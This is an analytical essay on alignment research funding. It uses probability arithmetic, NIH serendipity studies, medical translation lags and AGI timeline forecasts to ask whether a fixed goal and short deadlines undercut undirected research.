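# Whether a fixed goal and short timelines defeat the serendipity argument for alignment

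## How a fixed goal changes the odds

Defenders of alignment research that has no theory of impact (a stated account of how the work would lead to a wanted outcome) often rely on the serendipity argument. They say researchers don't need such an account, because research keeps turning out to have important uses that its authors never foresaw. People who raise the fixed-goal objection accept that unforeseen uses are common, but reply that work can be very likely to prove useful for something and still very unlikely to serve the one purpose a particular group cares about. Alignment researchers want advanced AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check the result, and a surprise contribution to weather forecasting would not help with that.

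### The arithmetic of many goals

The objection is at bottom a point about probability, and a made-up example brings it out. Take a finding from distant undirected research, meaning work done with no connection to alignment in mind, such as work on compilers or pure mathematics. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the finding has a 0.1% chance of serving any given goal, that there are 1,000 goals which somebody would like to reach, and that success at one goal carries no information about success at another. The finding misses any single goal with probability 0.999 and misses all of them with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. The chance that it serves at least one is therefore

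1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

With these numbers, a finding serves one goal on average, and nearly two in three findings serve at least one. Someone looking back at the findings would be right to conclude that research done without a goal in mind usually turns out to serve one. But only one finding in a thousand would serve a particular goal chosen beforehand.

To have an even chance of serving that goal, a funder needs about 693 projects, because 1 − 0.999^n = 0.5 when n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693. The same formula applies to other kinds of work. For exploratory research, meaning curiosity-driven work inside the field such as the open-ended study of neural networks, an illustrative chance is 0.5% per project. For directed research, which people choose because they expect it to solve a named problem, the illustrative chance is 5% when it has the right target.

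| Kind of project (illustrative figures) | Chance of serving the named goal | Projects needed for an even chance | Chance that 100 projects include a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed at the right target | 5% | 14 | 99% |
| Exploratory, inside the field | 0.5% | 139 | 39% |
| Distant and undirected | 0.1% | 693 | 9.5% |

Undirected research can still make sense for a large funder. On the same illustrative figures, a government that funds 1,000 distant projects has a 63% chance that at least one will serve any particular goal, and it also benefits from whatever those projects do for the other 999 goals. A national science budget is large enough to fund that many projects, and a government values progress on any of the goals. A small field with one goal has neither advantage, and a single researcher choosing her next project gets only one try.

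### Reading success stories backwards

The serendipity argument is appealing partly because people gather evidence for it by starting from something that worked and tracing its origins. Suppose there are 10,000 distant projects and 100 directed ones, with the illustrative success rates of 0.1% and 5%. On average, the distant projects produce ten successes and the directed ones five. A historian who interviews all fifteen successful teams will accurately report that two thirds of the breakthroughs came from people who were not trying to solve the problem. But a young researcher who reads that history and chooses a distant project over a directed one cuts her chance of success by a factor of fifty.

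The historian measured the probability that a project was undirected, given that it succeeded. The researcher needed the probability that a project succeeds, given that it is undirected. Bayes' rule connects the two by way of the number of projects of each kind. Write N for the number of projects and p for their chance of success, with subscripts u for undirected and d for directed. Then

odds that a success was undirected = (N_u / N_d) × (p_u / p_d).

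In the example, this comes to 100 × 1/50 = 2, or two undirected successes for each directed one. Histories of discovery supply this ratio of successes, but calculating the ratio of success rates also requires counting the projects that failed, which historians seldom study.

A prominent example of such a history in medicine is *Fundamental science behind today's important medicines* (2018), by Mark Fishman of Harvard and co-authors from the Novartis Institutes for BioMedical Research. It starts from other scientists' list of the 28 most transformative medicines in the United States between 1985 and 2009. According to Harvard Gazette's *For new medicines, turn to pioneers*, the researchers asked whether each discovery began with an observation about the roots of disease, whether the biologist thought it relevant to making a medicine, and how long that realisation took. They repeatedly checked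 their classifications with outside experts. Eight in ten of the medicines traced back to one or more fundamental discoveries that offered no clear path to a drug, a share that BioCentury's *Timelines illustrate links between fundamental science, innovative therapies* (2018) also reports.

The individual histories are persuasive. One family of blood-pressure drugs blocks an enzyme that helps produce angiotensin. Developing these drugs depended on the discovery of renin in 1898 and angiotensin in 1939, and on a 1956 account of how the enzyme works. Until the 1950s most doctors thought high blood pressure was harmless, so for much of that time few people had a reason to look for a drug to treat it.

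Still, Fishman's group estimated the probability that a transformative medicine had an undirected origin. Eight in ten means odds of four to one. By the formula above, undirected projects had the better success rate if there were fewer than four of them for every directed project, and the worse rate if there were more. A sample made up entirely of successes cannot show which was the case. Identifying the backward-reading error therefore removes an apparent piece of evidence that directed research does worse, but it does not prove that directed research does better.

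Some of the study's admirers still drew the stronger conclusion. Marc Kirschner of Harvard Medical School told the Harvard Gazette that, according to the study, the path to discovery lies through untargeted fundamental research. A second problem with that reading is that a medicine depends on many earlier discoveries, and the further back a historian traces them, the more likely she is to reach someone who was merely curious. Sorting medicines by where they began gives that first step all the credit, even though the same medicines later went through development programmes at drug companies, whose staff knew exactly what they were trying to make.

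Figures that start from research and count its later uses are lower. Li et al. (2017) linked life-science patents over a 27-year period to grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government agency that supports about a third of the country's biomedical research and development. *Taking Stock*, a review by the economist Bhaven Sampat of what is known about biomedical funding, reports their finding that 8% of NIH grants led directly to a patent and 31% produced an article that a private-sector patent cites. The review also cites later work by Sampat and three colleagues that starts from drugs and looks back to research. It found that 59% of the drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 have a patent whose text cites at least one NIH grant. Because the 59% is a share of drugs, using it as the odds for a new grant would greatly overstate them. The 31% is a share of grants, but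 it measures the chance that a grant contributes to any patent. It corresponds to the 63% in the illustrative example, where any goal would do, and doesn't measure the chance of reaching a goal named in advance.

### What the medical funding studies measure

Policymakers and scientists have argued over serendipity in American medical research since the 1940s. Much of the dispute has been between people with a broad goal and people with a narrow one. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, wrote in 1945 that discoveries relevant to medicine have often come from remote and unexpected sources. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the first NIH grants programme, wrote a year later that the bypaths of an investigation often lead to more important findings than the main roads. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted more planning, as did later campaigners against particular diseases.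 Sampat (2012) recounts in *Mission-oriented biomedical research at the NIH* that some of these campaigners grew frustrated enough during the War on Cancer to try to take the National Cancer Institute out of the NIH. Sampat also counts the serendipity hypothesis among the reasons for the agency's political success.

A campaigner against one disease is in much the same position as an alignment researcher, because a breakthrough against another disease is good news but does not achieve the campaigner's goal. That makes the NIH a useful place to test the objection. Most of its 27 institutes and centres exist to fight a kind of disease or to study a part of the body, so an observer can tell roughly what each grant was for.

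In a conference abstract, Sampat and Yaqub call serendipity "a hypothesis, not a fact" and describe a preliminary test of it. Sampat's 2014 working paper *Serendipity* compares the disease focus of NIH grants with that of the publications, patents and drugs that followed. Mark McKenna summarizes the main results in a review for the online law journal Jotwell. Between 50% and 60% of the publications fell outside the grant's main disease area, and nearly half of the drugs linked back to a grant in a different area. Among drugs that rest on patents owned by the NIH researchers themselves, about 30% traced back to basic grants with no disease focus. Of those that traced back to a disease-focused grant, 23% were first approved for a different disease area.

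The publication figure measures how likely a paper from a grant is to concern something other than the grant's disease. The drug figure is calculated in the other direction, from a drug back to the grants behind it. The campaigner wants to know the chance that a grant for one disease will help with another disease chosen in advance, and neither figure measures that.

McKenna also points out that a result can cross from one disease to another without surprising anyone. Some institutes fund basic research on purpose, some cover several diseases, and some applicants may have framed their projects to suit whichever institute had money. He doubts that this explains a flow as large as the one Sampat found. He then raises what amounts to the fixed-goal objection, writing that looser funding might yield a wider range of cancer treatments but less effective ones for particular cancers.

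A larger and later study shows how much the rate of unexpected results depends on how they are defined. In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) trained a text classifier on the topic labels that the NIH gives its grants, then used it to label the publications that those grants produced. The data covered 90,962 grants and about 1.25 million grant-publication pairs. In 70% of the pairs, the publication had at least one label that the grant lacked, which the team called an unexpected label. Only 13% of publications had nothing but unexpected labels, so the great majority concerned at least one of the grant's topics, and many also concerned others.

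Aslan and colleagues say that both sides can find support in their results. The 70% figure fell only to 66% in simulations that allowed for the classifier's mistakes. But the results are descriptive, and a topic label missing from a grant's abstract may not have surprised the grant holder. They also measured only the chance that a paper produced by a grant touches a new topic, which falls far short of showing that it solves a problem in that topic.

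*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) has the strongest design. The NIH may fund areas where discoveries are already likely, so comparing well-funded with poorly funded areas would mislead. The study instead relies on luck in how the agency awards grants. Some 180 committees, each devoted to a scientific topic, score the applications. Each institute then funds the applications assigned to it in order of rank until its budget runs out, and an application just above the cutoff is hardly better than one just below. For every combination of disease, scientific topic and year, the economists calculated how much money would have arrived if half of the applications near the cutoff had been funded. They treated the difference between the actual funding and this amount as a windfall. They then traced the money from grants to articles and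 from articles to patents held by private firms, across 14,085 such combinations.

An extra $10 million led to 2.7 additional private-sector patents. In the analysis by disease, the same sum produced 1.4 additional patents in the area that received the money and 2.2 in all other areas combined. These two estimates add up to more than 2.7, so neither is a share of the total, and both are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.9 and 1.1. When the economists dropped the windfall method and relied on statistical controls alone, the order reversed, with 2.7 patents in the same area and 2.3 elsewhere. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, the earlier working paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), gives a total of 2.3 patents, which Sampat's review repeats.

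The paper emphasizes that over half of the resulting patents cross disease lines, which is the right emphasis for a government that cares about health in general. A campaigner for one disease also needs to know how many of those patents reach that disease. If the 2.2 patents that cross disease lines are spread evenly among the 26 institutes and centres that didn't provide the funding, each gets about 0.085, against 1.4 for the area that was funded, a ratio of roughly 17 to 1. The working paper's figures give almost the same ratio, and the estimates without windfalls give about 30 to 1. An even spread is a simplification, because closely related diseases must get more than an even share and remote ones less, and some of the centres don't focus on a particular disease. This is still the pattern the fixed-goal objection predicts, with plenty of benefit to other areas in total but little to any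 one chosen beforehand.

This is the only one of the studies with a serious claim to have isolated cause and effect. It also comes closest to measuring the quantity in dispute, which is how much a given goal gains from money spent on it and from money spent on something else. But it measures patents, most of which never become treatments, and the same $10 million yields only about 0.08 extra patents tied to advanced drug candidates. Firms also cite articles in patents for legal reasons, so some citations may not show that the research contributed to the invention. All of the money went to biomedical research, so "another area" in these data means a neighbouring one. One of the paper's examples is a study of cell division in frog embryos, which the National Cancer Institute might fund and which might also help people who work on tissue regeneration or ageing. The paper doesn't measure what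 medicine gains from work in a distant field such as compilers.

### Luck on the way to a chosen goal

Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, gives good reason to doubt that serendipity happens only in undirected work, as the discussion so far has assumed. Working in the archive of Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who brought the word into the social sciences, he collected discoveries that somebody had called serendipitous. He sorted them into four types, based on whether the researcher was trying to solve a defined problem and whether the discovery solved that problem or another one.

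| Type | Search | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Targeted | The problem in hand, by an unexpected route | After ten years of trying to make rubber withstand heat, Goodyear let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Walpolian | Targeted | A different problem | Investigators of a mustard-gas explosion in 1943 noticed falling white-cell counts, which led to modern chemotherapy |
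| Bushian | Untargeted | A problem that already existed | Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and found saccharin |
| Stephanian | Untargeted | A problem that arose later | Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later learned of motorists injured by flying glass |

For someone with a fixed goal, the types differ enormously in value. Mertonian luck achieves the goal by definition. The other three types achieve it only if the problem solved happens to be the one the person had in mind, so the earlier figures of 1,000 goals and 0.1% apply again. A researcher with one goal who hopes for luck therefore does best to work on that goal and leave room for accidents. Yaqub similarly argues that Mertonian serendipity calls for a diversity of methods. He concludes that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the case for basic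 research or weaken the case for targeted research. He adds that the case for basic science would look weaker if lucky discoveries turned out to be as common in targeted work as elsewhere.

The NIH data offer some support. Some grants answer a call for work on a specified problem, while others fund topics that scientists chose. Aslan and colleagues found that publications from the first kind were about four percentage points more likely to have an unexpected label, after adjusting for the size and type of grant. Other measures showed the opposite, with disease-focused grants having a somewhat lower share of unexpected labels. All the differences are small, and they give no reason to think that researchers must give up a target to make unexpected findings.

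One cannot tell from Yaqub's collection how common each type is. He required only that a story be plausible, he had no sample of failures to compare with the successes, and he admits that the classification can depend on how far back one starts. Goodyear, for example, seems not to have been looking for anything if one leaves out the ten years before his discovery. Yaqub also argues, in favour of untargeted research, that a few lucky finds may matter more than many ordinary ones, as with the long chain of accidents that led from quinine through synthetic dyes to penicillin. The illustrative sums above do not account for this because they count every success equally. For a fixed goal, however, a discovery's size matters only so far as the discovery helps with that goal, and a finding that transforms the chemical industry may not help at all.

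### Whether the goals are really independent

Defenders of undirected work can fairly object that the example treats a finding's chances of serving each of the 1,000 goals as independent, when in practice they are related. A new instrument or general method may serve hundreds of goals at once, and a finding that serves none of the goals closest to it will probably not serve more distant ones either.

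The complaint about independence is true, but it matters less than one might expect. Consider two extreme cases without independence, each keeping the illustrative 0.1% chance that a finding serves any given goal. In the first, one finding in a thousand is a universal tool that serves all 1,000 goals and the rest serve none, so the chance that a finding is useful for something is 0.1%. In the second, every finding serves exactly one goal, with each goal equally likely, so that chance is 100%. The chance that a finding serves the named goal is 0.1% in both cases. How the goals are related therefore affects how impressive undirected research looks from the outside, but not how likely a finding is to help someone with one goal.

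Independence between projects matters more. The figure of 693 depends on each project succeeding or failing independently of the others. If many fail for a shared reason, running more of them helps less. The same is true of the 14 directed projects, which would all fail if they shared a mistaken idea of the target. The reply that nobody yet knows alignment's real target starts from this possibility.

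The objection is weakened by its assumption that all undirected research faces the same odds, which is plainly false. Spillovers in medicine tend to reach closely related fields. When Aslan and colleagues merged similar topic labels into 32 clusters, so that "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health" no longer counted as different subjects, the share of publications with an unexpected label fell from 70% to 58%. About a sixth of the apparent surprises had therefore been in closely related topics. Yaqub remarks that a step from microbiology to pathology is quite unlike a step from physics to biology, and that spillovers between distant fields are common only between certain pairs, such as physics and medicine, where physics contributed lasers, X-rays and MRI scanners.

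Exploratory work on neural networks starts very close to the goal, because today's advanced AI systems are neural networks. Somebody who studies how such networks learn is examining what alignment researchers need to control, whether or not she has a use in mind, so her odds are probably better than a compiler specialist's. The illustrative figures put them at 0.5% per project against 0.1%, which cuts the number of projects needed for an even chance of success from 693 to 139. The gap between directed and undirected work then shrinks from fifty-fold to ten-fold. The 17 to 1 ratio in the NIH data suggests that a gap of roughly this size between aimed and neighbouring research is plausible, although medical patents are not a sound basis for estimating the odds of success in alignment.

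General tools support the serendipity argument less than nearness to the goal does. A tool that serves hundreds of purposes may well serve alignment too, but the average chance that undirected work helps alignment already includes that possibility, whatever the true average is. A researcher can claim better odds than the average only if she has some reason to expect her project in particular to yield a general tool that alignment could use. That reason would be most of a theory of impact. Many other groups would also have a motive to fund such a tool, so it may well arrive without any help from the few people whose goal is alignment.

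The objection is therefore strongest against anyone who defends compilers or pure mathematics as alignment research on grounds of serendipity alone. They would need to show that the odds are far better than they look, and the evidence from medicine doesn't help, because nearly all of it concerns ideas passing between neighbouring fields. The objection is much weaker against exploratory work on neural networks, though it still leaves such work well behind directed work that has the right target. A researcher who studies neural networks out of curiosity can answer that her subject is the system that has to be aligned, which is a reason to expect her findings to matter more for alignment than for most other goals. But that answer relies on her subject's connection to the goal, which the serendipity argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

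## Whether findings can arrive before they are needed

A finding that would help with alignment is of no use if it comes after developers have built the systems that needed it. According to the deadline objection, most unforeseen uses will come too late because they usually take longer to appear than the time left before alignment is needed. This would hold even for a compiler project certain to help with alignment eventually. The objection's strength depends on how much time remains and how long findings take to become useful.

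### What counts as the deadline

The deadline is the last date on which a finding can still change how developers build the decisive systems, meaning those so capable that a failure of alignment would be very hard to undo. Many people approximate the deadline by a forecast date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. The deadline can be earlier or later than that date.

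The deadline for findings could come before AGI because developers choose their training methods well before they release a system and need time to test a new method before relying on it. If a company also uses one generation of AI to design the next, a flaw in the earlier generation may carry over, so a finding would have to arrive in time for the earlier generation. But the deadline could also come after AGI if the first general systems are weak enough, or supervised closely enough, for developers to correct mistakes and retrain the systems as better methods appear.

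The vagueness of the term "AGI" makes the gap harder to judge. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord cites a *Nature* article from that February arguing that the best current AI already counts as AGI. If so, AGI has arrived and developers can still change how they build its successors. Ord prefers to plan around "transformative AI", loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He expects its arrival to disrupt plans that haven't produced results by then. The arrival of transformative AI is closer to the deadline for findings, but its developers will have made the important choices some time earlier.

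Findings have different deadlines. A new training method has to exist before training starts, but a tool for inspecting finished models could still help if it arrived just before release.

### How long medical findings take to become treatments

A lag is the time between a finding and its first practical use for the goal in question. Medicine has some of the best records of lags, because journals, patents and drug approvals put dates on many of the steps.

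In *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), which Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes at length, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues measured how long well-known treatments took to go from discovery to a first highly cited study. They looked at treatments from 1990 to 2004 that at least one study with 1,000 or more citations had claimed were effective. They dated each discovery to the earliest article on how to prepare, isolate or synthesise the treatment, or to the earliest patent if that came first. The median lag was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years.

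That median includes treatments that turned out to work less well than the famous study reported, or not at all. Those treatments had a median lag of 44 years, compared with 17 for treatments whose results held up. Vitamin E and oestrogens, for example, had been available for decades before observational studies in the 1990s found implausibly large survival benefits. The fairer figure is 17 years, because it counts only treatments that held up, though it rises to about 22 if the lag is measured from the first description of any drug in the same class. Some treatments were much faster, and the shortest lag among those that held up was four years.

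The team looked only at treatments that became famous, so its figures don't show how many findings never led to anything. *Life Cycle of Translational Research* also cites an earlier study that started with findings and tracked what became of them, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). It followed 101 findings that major basic-science journals published between 1979 and 1983, each with a claim of clear clinical potential. By 2003, five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was in extensive use. About a quarter had led to a clinical trial after 20 years, according to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*. Findings that hadn't led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to do so later, which suggests that many unused findings will stay unused.

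The scientists behind these 101 findings already had a medical use in mind. When nobody has foreseen a use, someone must first notice that the finding is relevant, which can take many years. Unforeseen uses therefore probably have longer lags than these figures suggest, although neither study measured them separately. The 2003 study found that human testing came about eight times faster when an author of the original article worked in industry, with a 95% confidence interval from three to 19. A company that already wants a treatment may well speed up its development. But companies may also join projects that are already close to a treatment, so their involvement probably doesn't explain the whole eightfold difference.

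Measured lags also depend heavily on which events researchers choose as the start and end. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on lags in health research and found that few were comparable. One set of drug histories gave an average of 28 years from the enabling science to the market, with a range of 11 to 67. Another study, of manufactured goods including drugs, gave about seven years from academic research to a commercial product. One well-known source for the often-repeated claim that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice got that number by adding together separate studies of different stages. Morris and colleagues conclude that searching for a single average is a mistake.

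Even so, a long lag does much less harm to a health service than to someone with a deadline, because a late treatment still helps patients who fall ill afterwards, while an alignment finding that misses the deadline may help nobody. Morris and colleagues describe an estimate that the health gains from British research on heart disease were worth a 9% annual return, assuming a lag of 17 years. The estimated return was 13% with a 10-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag.

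### Whether software moves faster

A new method for training neural networks doesn't need a clinical trial, so there is good reason to expect shorter lags in software. In two of the drug-development studies reviewed by Morris and colleagues, the time from the start of clinical testing to an application for approval was about six years. Subtracting six years from the medical medians of 17 and 24 years leaves 11 and 18. This estimate is rough, because it combines figures from different studies in a way that Morris and colleagues criticise. But it suggests that trials account for less than half of the lag, and that most of the time goes on steps that a software field might also need.

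One study in the review covers new statistical techniques in medicine, the closest case to software. Anyone who reads about such a technique can try it at once, yet an article introducing one took four to six years to collect 25 citations. Somebody may have used the technique much sooner, so these figures describe how long it took to become known.

Lags can also grow. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* reports that scientific findings took an average of about five years from publication to appear in a clean-energy patent in the 1980s, and about eight years more recently. Faster communication evidently did not shorten the lag. A working product would take longer than a patent.

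Famous examples from AI include both fast and slow adoption. Ord notes that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models and no transformers, the network design they are based on. The transformer went from new idea to worldwide use in well under a decade. However, its inventors were trying to improve machine translation, so its use in language software was unsurprising. Artificial neural networks date from the 1940s but came to dominate AI only in the 2010s. Both examples are famous because they succeeded, so neither shows what is typical.

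Alignment does have one advantage over medicine, because only a few companies build the most advanced systems. A company convinced by a new method could use it in its next training run, whereas thousands of doctors may have to change their habits before a new treatment is widely used. This shortens the last stage, when developers already know that a finding matters to them, but it doesn't help them notice that a paper on compilers is relevant to their problem.

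### How much time forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree widely about how much time is left, and they often have different events in mind. Ord's essay for Forethought gives several examples.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, in January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
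| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Ord's view had changed little by July 2026, when he argued in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that transformative AI is likely a decade away.

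Forecasts have also moved quickly. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. Kokotajlo's median for a similar event was 2027 a few years ago and has since moved later. Anyone planning around one of today's medians should therefore expect it to change.

The range within a single forecast can be wider than the gap between two forecasters. Kokotajlo has a reputation for expecting advanced AI very soon, but he gives only a 28% chance that it will arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He gives 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later dates. Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range. For the deadline objection, this means a finding's deadline could be two years away or twenty.

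### Combining the lag with the deadline

A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that lags follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve. Most lags are then moderate and a few are very long. If the median lag is m years and the deadline is T years away, the share of eventual uses that arrive in time is

share in time = Φ( ln(T / m) / σ ),

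where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and σ measures how spread out the lags are. The example sets σ at 0.8, so that about two thirds of lags fall between m divided by 2.2 and m multiplied by 2.2. This is close to the spread in medicine, where the middle half of lags from 14 to 44 years implies a σ of about 0.85.

A median of 20 years, roughly what the medical studies found, can represent slow research, and a median of three years can represent research that somebody is waiting to use.

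| Deadline (illustrative figures) | Share in time, median lag 20 years | Share in time, median lag 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years away | 0.2% | 31% |
| 5 years away | 4% | 74% |
| 7 years away | 9% | 86% |
| 15 years away | 36% | 98% |
| Equally likely to be 2 or 15 years away | 18% | 64% |

With five years left, 96% of the uses of slow research come too late. These shares cover only findings that would eventually prove useful to alignment, so they reduce odds that were already low. In the earlier illustrative figures, a distant undirected project had a 0.1% chance of serving alignment. If such projects have a median lag of 20 years, the chance of doing so within five years is about 0.004%, and a funder would need about 16,700 projects, up from 693, for an even chance of one success in time. A directed project with the right target and a median lag of three years has a 3.7% chance of succeeding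 in time, so the number needed rises only from 14 to 19. The directed project's advantage grows from fifty-fold to almost 900-fold.

The number of exploratory projects a funder needs depends heavily on the lag. Suppose, for illustration, that each project has a 0.5% chance of eventually proving useful. With five years left, a funder would need 188 projects for an even chance of a useful result in time if the median lag is three years, and about 3,300 if it is 20. A researcher who studies today's neural networks may be close enough to the people who build them for her findings to spread quickly, while someone who develops an abstract theory of agency may not be. The deadline objection can therefore be weak against one exploratory project and very strong against another, even when both are equally likely to prove useful eventually.

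Uncertainty about the deadline raises the share of uses of slow research expected to arrive in time. If the deadline is equally likely to be two or 15 years away, the expected share is 18%, compared with 14% if the deadline is certain to be 8.5 years away, the average of the two. The share is higher because the 15-year case adds more than the two-year case takes away. For fast research, the same uncertainty lowers the share from 90% to 64%. Over 99% of the timely uses of slow research come from the 15-year case, so anyone who funds such research is relying on a late deadline.

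The published forecasts lead to similar conclusions. If Kokotajlo's four probabilities are given deadlines of 1.5, 5, 9 and 20 years, with the same illustrative lags, about 16% of the uses of slow research arrive in time, compared with 67% for fast research. Roughly three quarters of that 16% comes from the 24% chance that the AI arrives late. A lognormal curve fitted roughly to Ord's forecast gives about 37% for slow research and 81% for fast. Both calculations treat the arrival of the AI as the deadline, so the percentages would be lower if developers make the important choices earlier.

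The deadline objection is less decisive on these figures than with a fixed five-year deadline. Even on the forecast of someone who expects advanced AI soon, slow research keeps about a sixth of its value, so anyone who thought it would eventually be ten times as valuable as fast research would still have reason to fund it. Under the illustrative success rates, though, distant undirected work is only a fiftieth as likely to succeed as directed work with the right target, even before accounting for the lag.

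The spread of the lags is also uncertain. If σ were 1.2 instead of 0.8, the share of slow uses arriving within five years would rise from 4% to 12%, because a wider spread produces more unusually fast cases. The medical data give some support for 0.8, but these figures are not a precise forecast for alignment.

Ord does a simpler version of this calculation for his own work. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of coming sooner, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He also guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. But Ord knows roughly when a book will come out and what he wants it to achieve, while someone counting on an unforeseen use knows neither, so the 80%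 does not carry over to distant undirected research.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

A deadline can also be a reason to start slow work at once. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that some alignment research must happen in sequence, so adding people will not speed it up. In his deliberately simple model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at the same time, and the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years. A team of 180 researchers could finish the first part in five years, but the second would still take 25.

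In this model, if AGI is 26 years away, an event that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if the same event lets researchers finish all 900 years of the divisible work. Soares thinks that many researchers can observe the behaviour of existing systems in parallel, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is more like the work behind general relativity, which needed somebody to spend years rethinking the basics. He adds that a field sometimes has to raise a new generation on imperfect concepts before anyone can replace them. He expects a handful of years, at best, between the first rudimentary AGI and the point where it is too late, which would leave little time for this process even if thousands of people joined the field.

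Medical research gives a rough idea of how long a sequence of findings can take. Morris and colleagues describe a study that traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of articles, each citing the one before. The time from the first generation to the fourth ranged from 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, to 21 years for intravenous feeding, or about four to seven years per step. A citation doesn't prove that the later work had to wait for the earlier, so some of those steps might have gone faster with more people. Still, if alignment needs three more steps and they take as long as these did, the last would miss a deadline ten years away.

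The model assumes that success requires the sequential part. If engineers can make each generation of AI safe enough to help with the next, they might never need a complete theory of minds, and most of the work could be done in parallel. Soares's examples also come mainly from mathematics and physics, where sequential work is common. In engineering, large teams often speed up progress. He would reply that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem.

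Even if Soares is right, his argument doesn't favour undirected research in particular, since a researcher can spend 25 years on one named problem and a curiosity-driven project can take six months. The argument supports starting early on work that has to happen in sequence. It also implies that such work is almost worthless if the deadline is close, because a 25-year task can't be finished in five years. Kokotajlo gives about a 10% chance that expert-level AI is more than 25 years away, so on his forecast the task in Soares's model has only about that chance of being finished in time.

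*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) considers a broader set of reasons for working early or late. Ord argues that people are nearsighted about the future, so someone who works on a distant risk may pick the wrong problem, or solve one that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway. This is a reason to do direct work later. Other work is better done early, such as training people, recruiting others, and changing a field's direction before it has gone far the wrong way. Ord also sees reason to start early on work that takes many successive steps, since these must be done in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

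Ord was least sure about this last reason. The business examples he knew spanned a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25, and he did not know how many years ahead such work would need to start. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. At the time, a survey of 174 experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, which left more than 25 years. Much of that time has passed and some forecasts now give much shorter timelines, so the case for waiting is weaker than when he wrote.

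Defending slow undirected research by pointing to a late deadline still faces a difficulty. If the deadline is 15 years away, a researcher could wait ten years, study the problem once it is closer, and then start a directed project. In the illustrative figures, any success from that project would have a 74% chance of coming in time, compared with 36% for a slow undirected project started today. A late deadline therefore helps directed research too, because it gives researchers time to find a better target. Starting slow research early has a clear advantage only when some of its steps could not be sped up later, which has to be argued case by case.

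### Whether automated research would shorten the lag

AI that does research could make findings useful sooner. In the illustrative formula, halving the median lag from 20 years to 10 raises the share of uses that arrive within five years from 4% to 19%. But the formula depends only on the ratio of the deadline to the median lag, so if automation also halves the time until the decisive systems exist, the share stays at 4%. Automation helps only if it speeds up alignment research and developers' adoption of it more than it speeds up AI development.

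Some stages will probably speed up much more than others. Suppose a 20-year lag consists of ten years of research and ten years of waiting for people to notice, trust and adopt the result. If AI makes the research ten times faster and leaves the waiting unchanged, the lag only falls to 11 years, and about 16% of uses arrive within five years. The same reasoning applies to Soares's sequential tasks, which must be done in order. Running a thousand copies of an AI researcher doesn't help with them, but a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person might.

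It also matters which kind of research AI can do. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord says that the prospects for AI improving itself largely depend on whether progress comes mostly from hill climbing, meaning many small steps that each improve a measurable result, or from rare creative ideas. His examples of such ideas are connectionism, which approaches intelligence through networks of simple units, and the view of intelligence as compression. In the summer of 2026, he thought that current models might manage hill climbing but had not shown that they could produce the rarer ideas. Newer models could quickly overturn that assessment. As long as it holds, automation would help most with directed work that has a measurable target and least with the conceptual work that Soares thinks will take longest.

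Automation could also help undirected research by shortening the lag before an unforeseen use. Much of that lag may consist of waiting for someone who knows about both the finding and the problem. An AI system that has read nearly everything could connect the two in days, and if it did so reliably, the medical lags would be a poor guide to future ones. But the benefit would come mainly from existing papers, and a new paper on compilers would add very little to them. A funder who believed this could happen would do better to pay for the search than for more undirected research.

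### Whether a slowdown would help

Companies or governments could also postpone the deadline by slowing the development of advanced AI. In the illustrative figures, moving it from five years to seven raises the share of slow uses that arrive in time from about 4% to about 9%, which more than doubles the value of slow research. But the share for fast research rises by more percentage points, from 74% to 86%. The deadline would have to move to 20 years for half of the slow uses to arrive in time.

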